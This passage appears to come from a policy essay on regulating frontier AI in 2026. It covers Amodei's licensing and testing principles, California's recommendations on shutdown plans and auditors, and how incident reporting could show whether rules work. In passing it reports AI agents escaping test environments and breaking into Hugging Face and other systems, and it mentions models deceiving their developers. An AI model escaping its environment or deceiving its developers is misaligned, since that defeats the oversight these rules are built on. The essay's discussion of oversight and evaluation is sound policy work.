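In June 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress openly give the government a limited power of this kind. Under his proposal, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, a qualified third party would test the most powerful models, and the government could block those that posed unacceptable risks. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

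In November he set out five principles for a law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.
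- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
- The 60-to-90-day wait before using a new model to build its successor would have an exception for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it.
- Capability thresholds would limit the pace of development.

The most important change since June is that the regulator's power would begin before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits.

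California may act sooner. Random Lengths News reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. These are only recommendations, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

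A state power to shut down models could repeat the problems of the summer. It would be easier to defend if the law defined what counts as an emergency, limited how long an order could last without a court's approval, and let hospitals and similar users switch to another model before a shutdown where that was safe.

Congress has passed little AI legislation so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

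### Will the rules show whether incidents fall?

None of these rules has yet produced public data that could show an effect on incidents. SB 53 comes closest, because companies must send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. New York's reporting has not begun, European companies report to regulators rather than to the public, and nothing from the federal review has to be published.

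California's summary may also leave out much of what happened in 2026. The law counts a loss-of-control incident as critical if it causes death or injury, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are not known to have hurt anyone. Some might count under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. Expanding incident reporting, as the state recommends, would help, especially if it covered near misses and recorded how much work the agents were doing.

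Comparing states won't help much, because the same few companies sell the same models everywhere. Comparing years is also difficult, because the law took effect just as agents became much better at hacking. Incidents could rise even if the law prevented some.

California could get better evidence from its new verification organisations. If they can't inspect everything at once, the state could choose at random which test environments they visit first, as Cal/OSHA did with workplaces, and compare escapes from those environments with escapes from the ones not yet inspected. It would have to randomise environments rather than companies, because there are too few companies. However, a company that learned of a fault from one inspection might repair all its environments at once. That would improve safety but hide the benefit of the inspection, because the uninspected environments would improve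 too.
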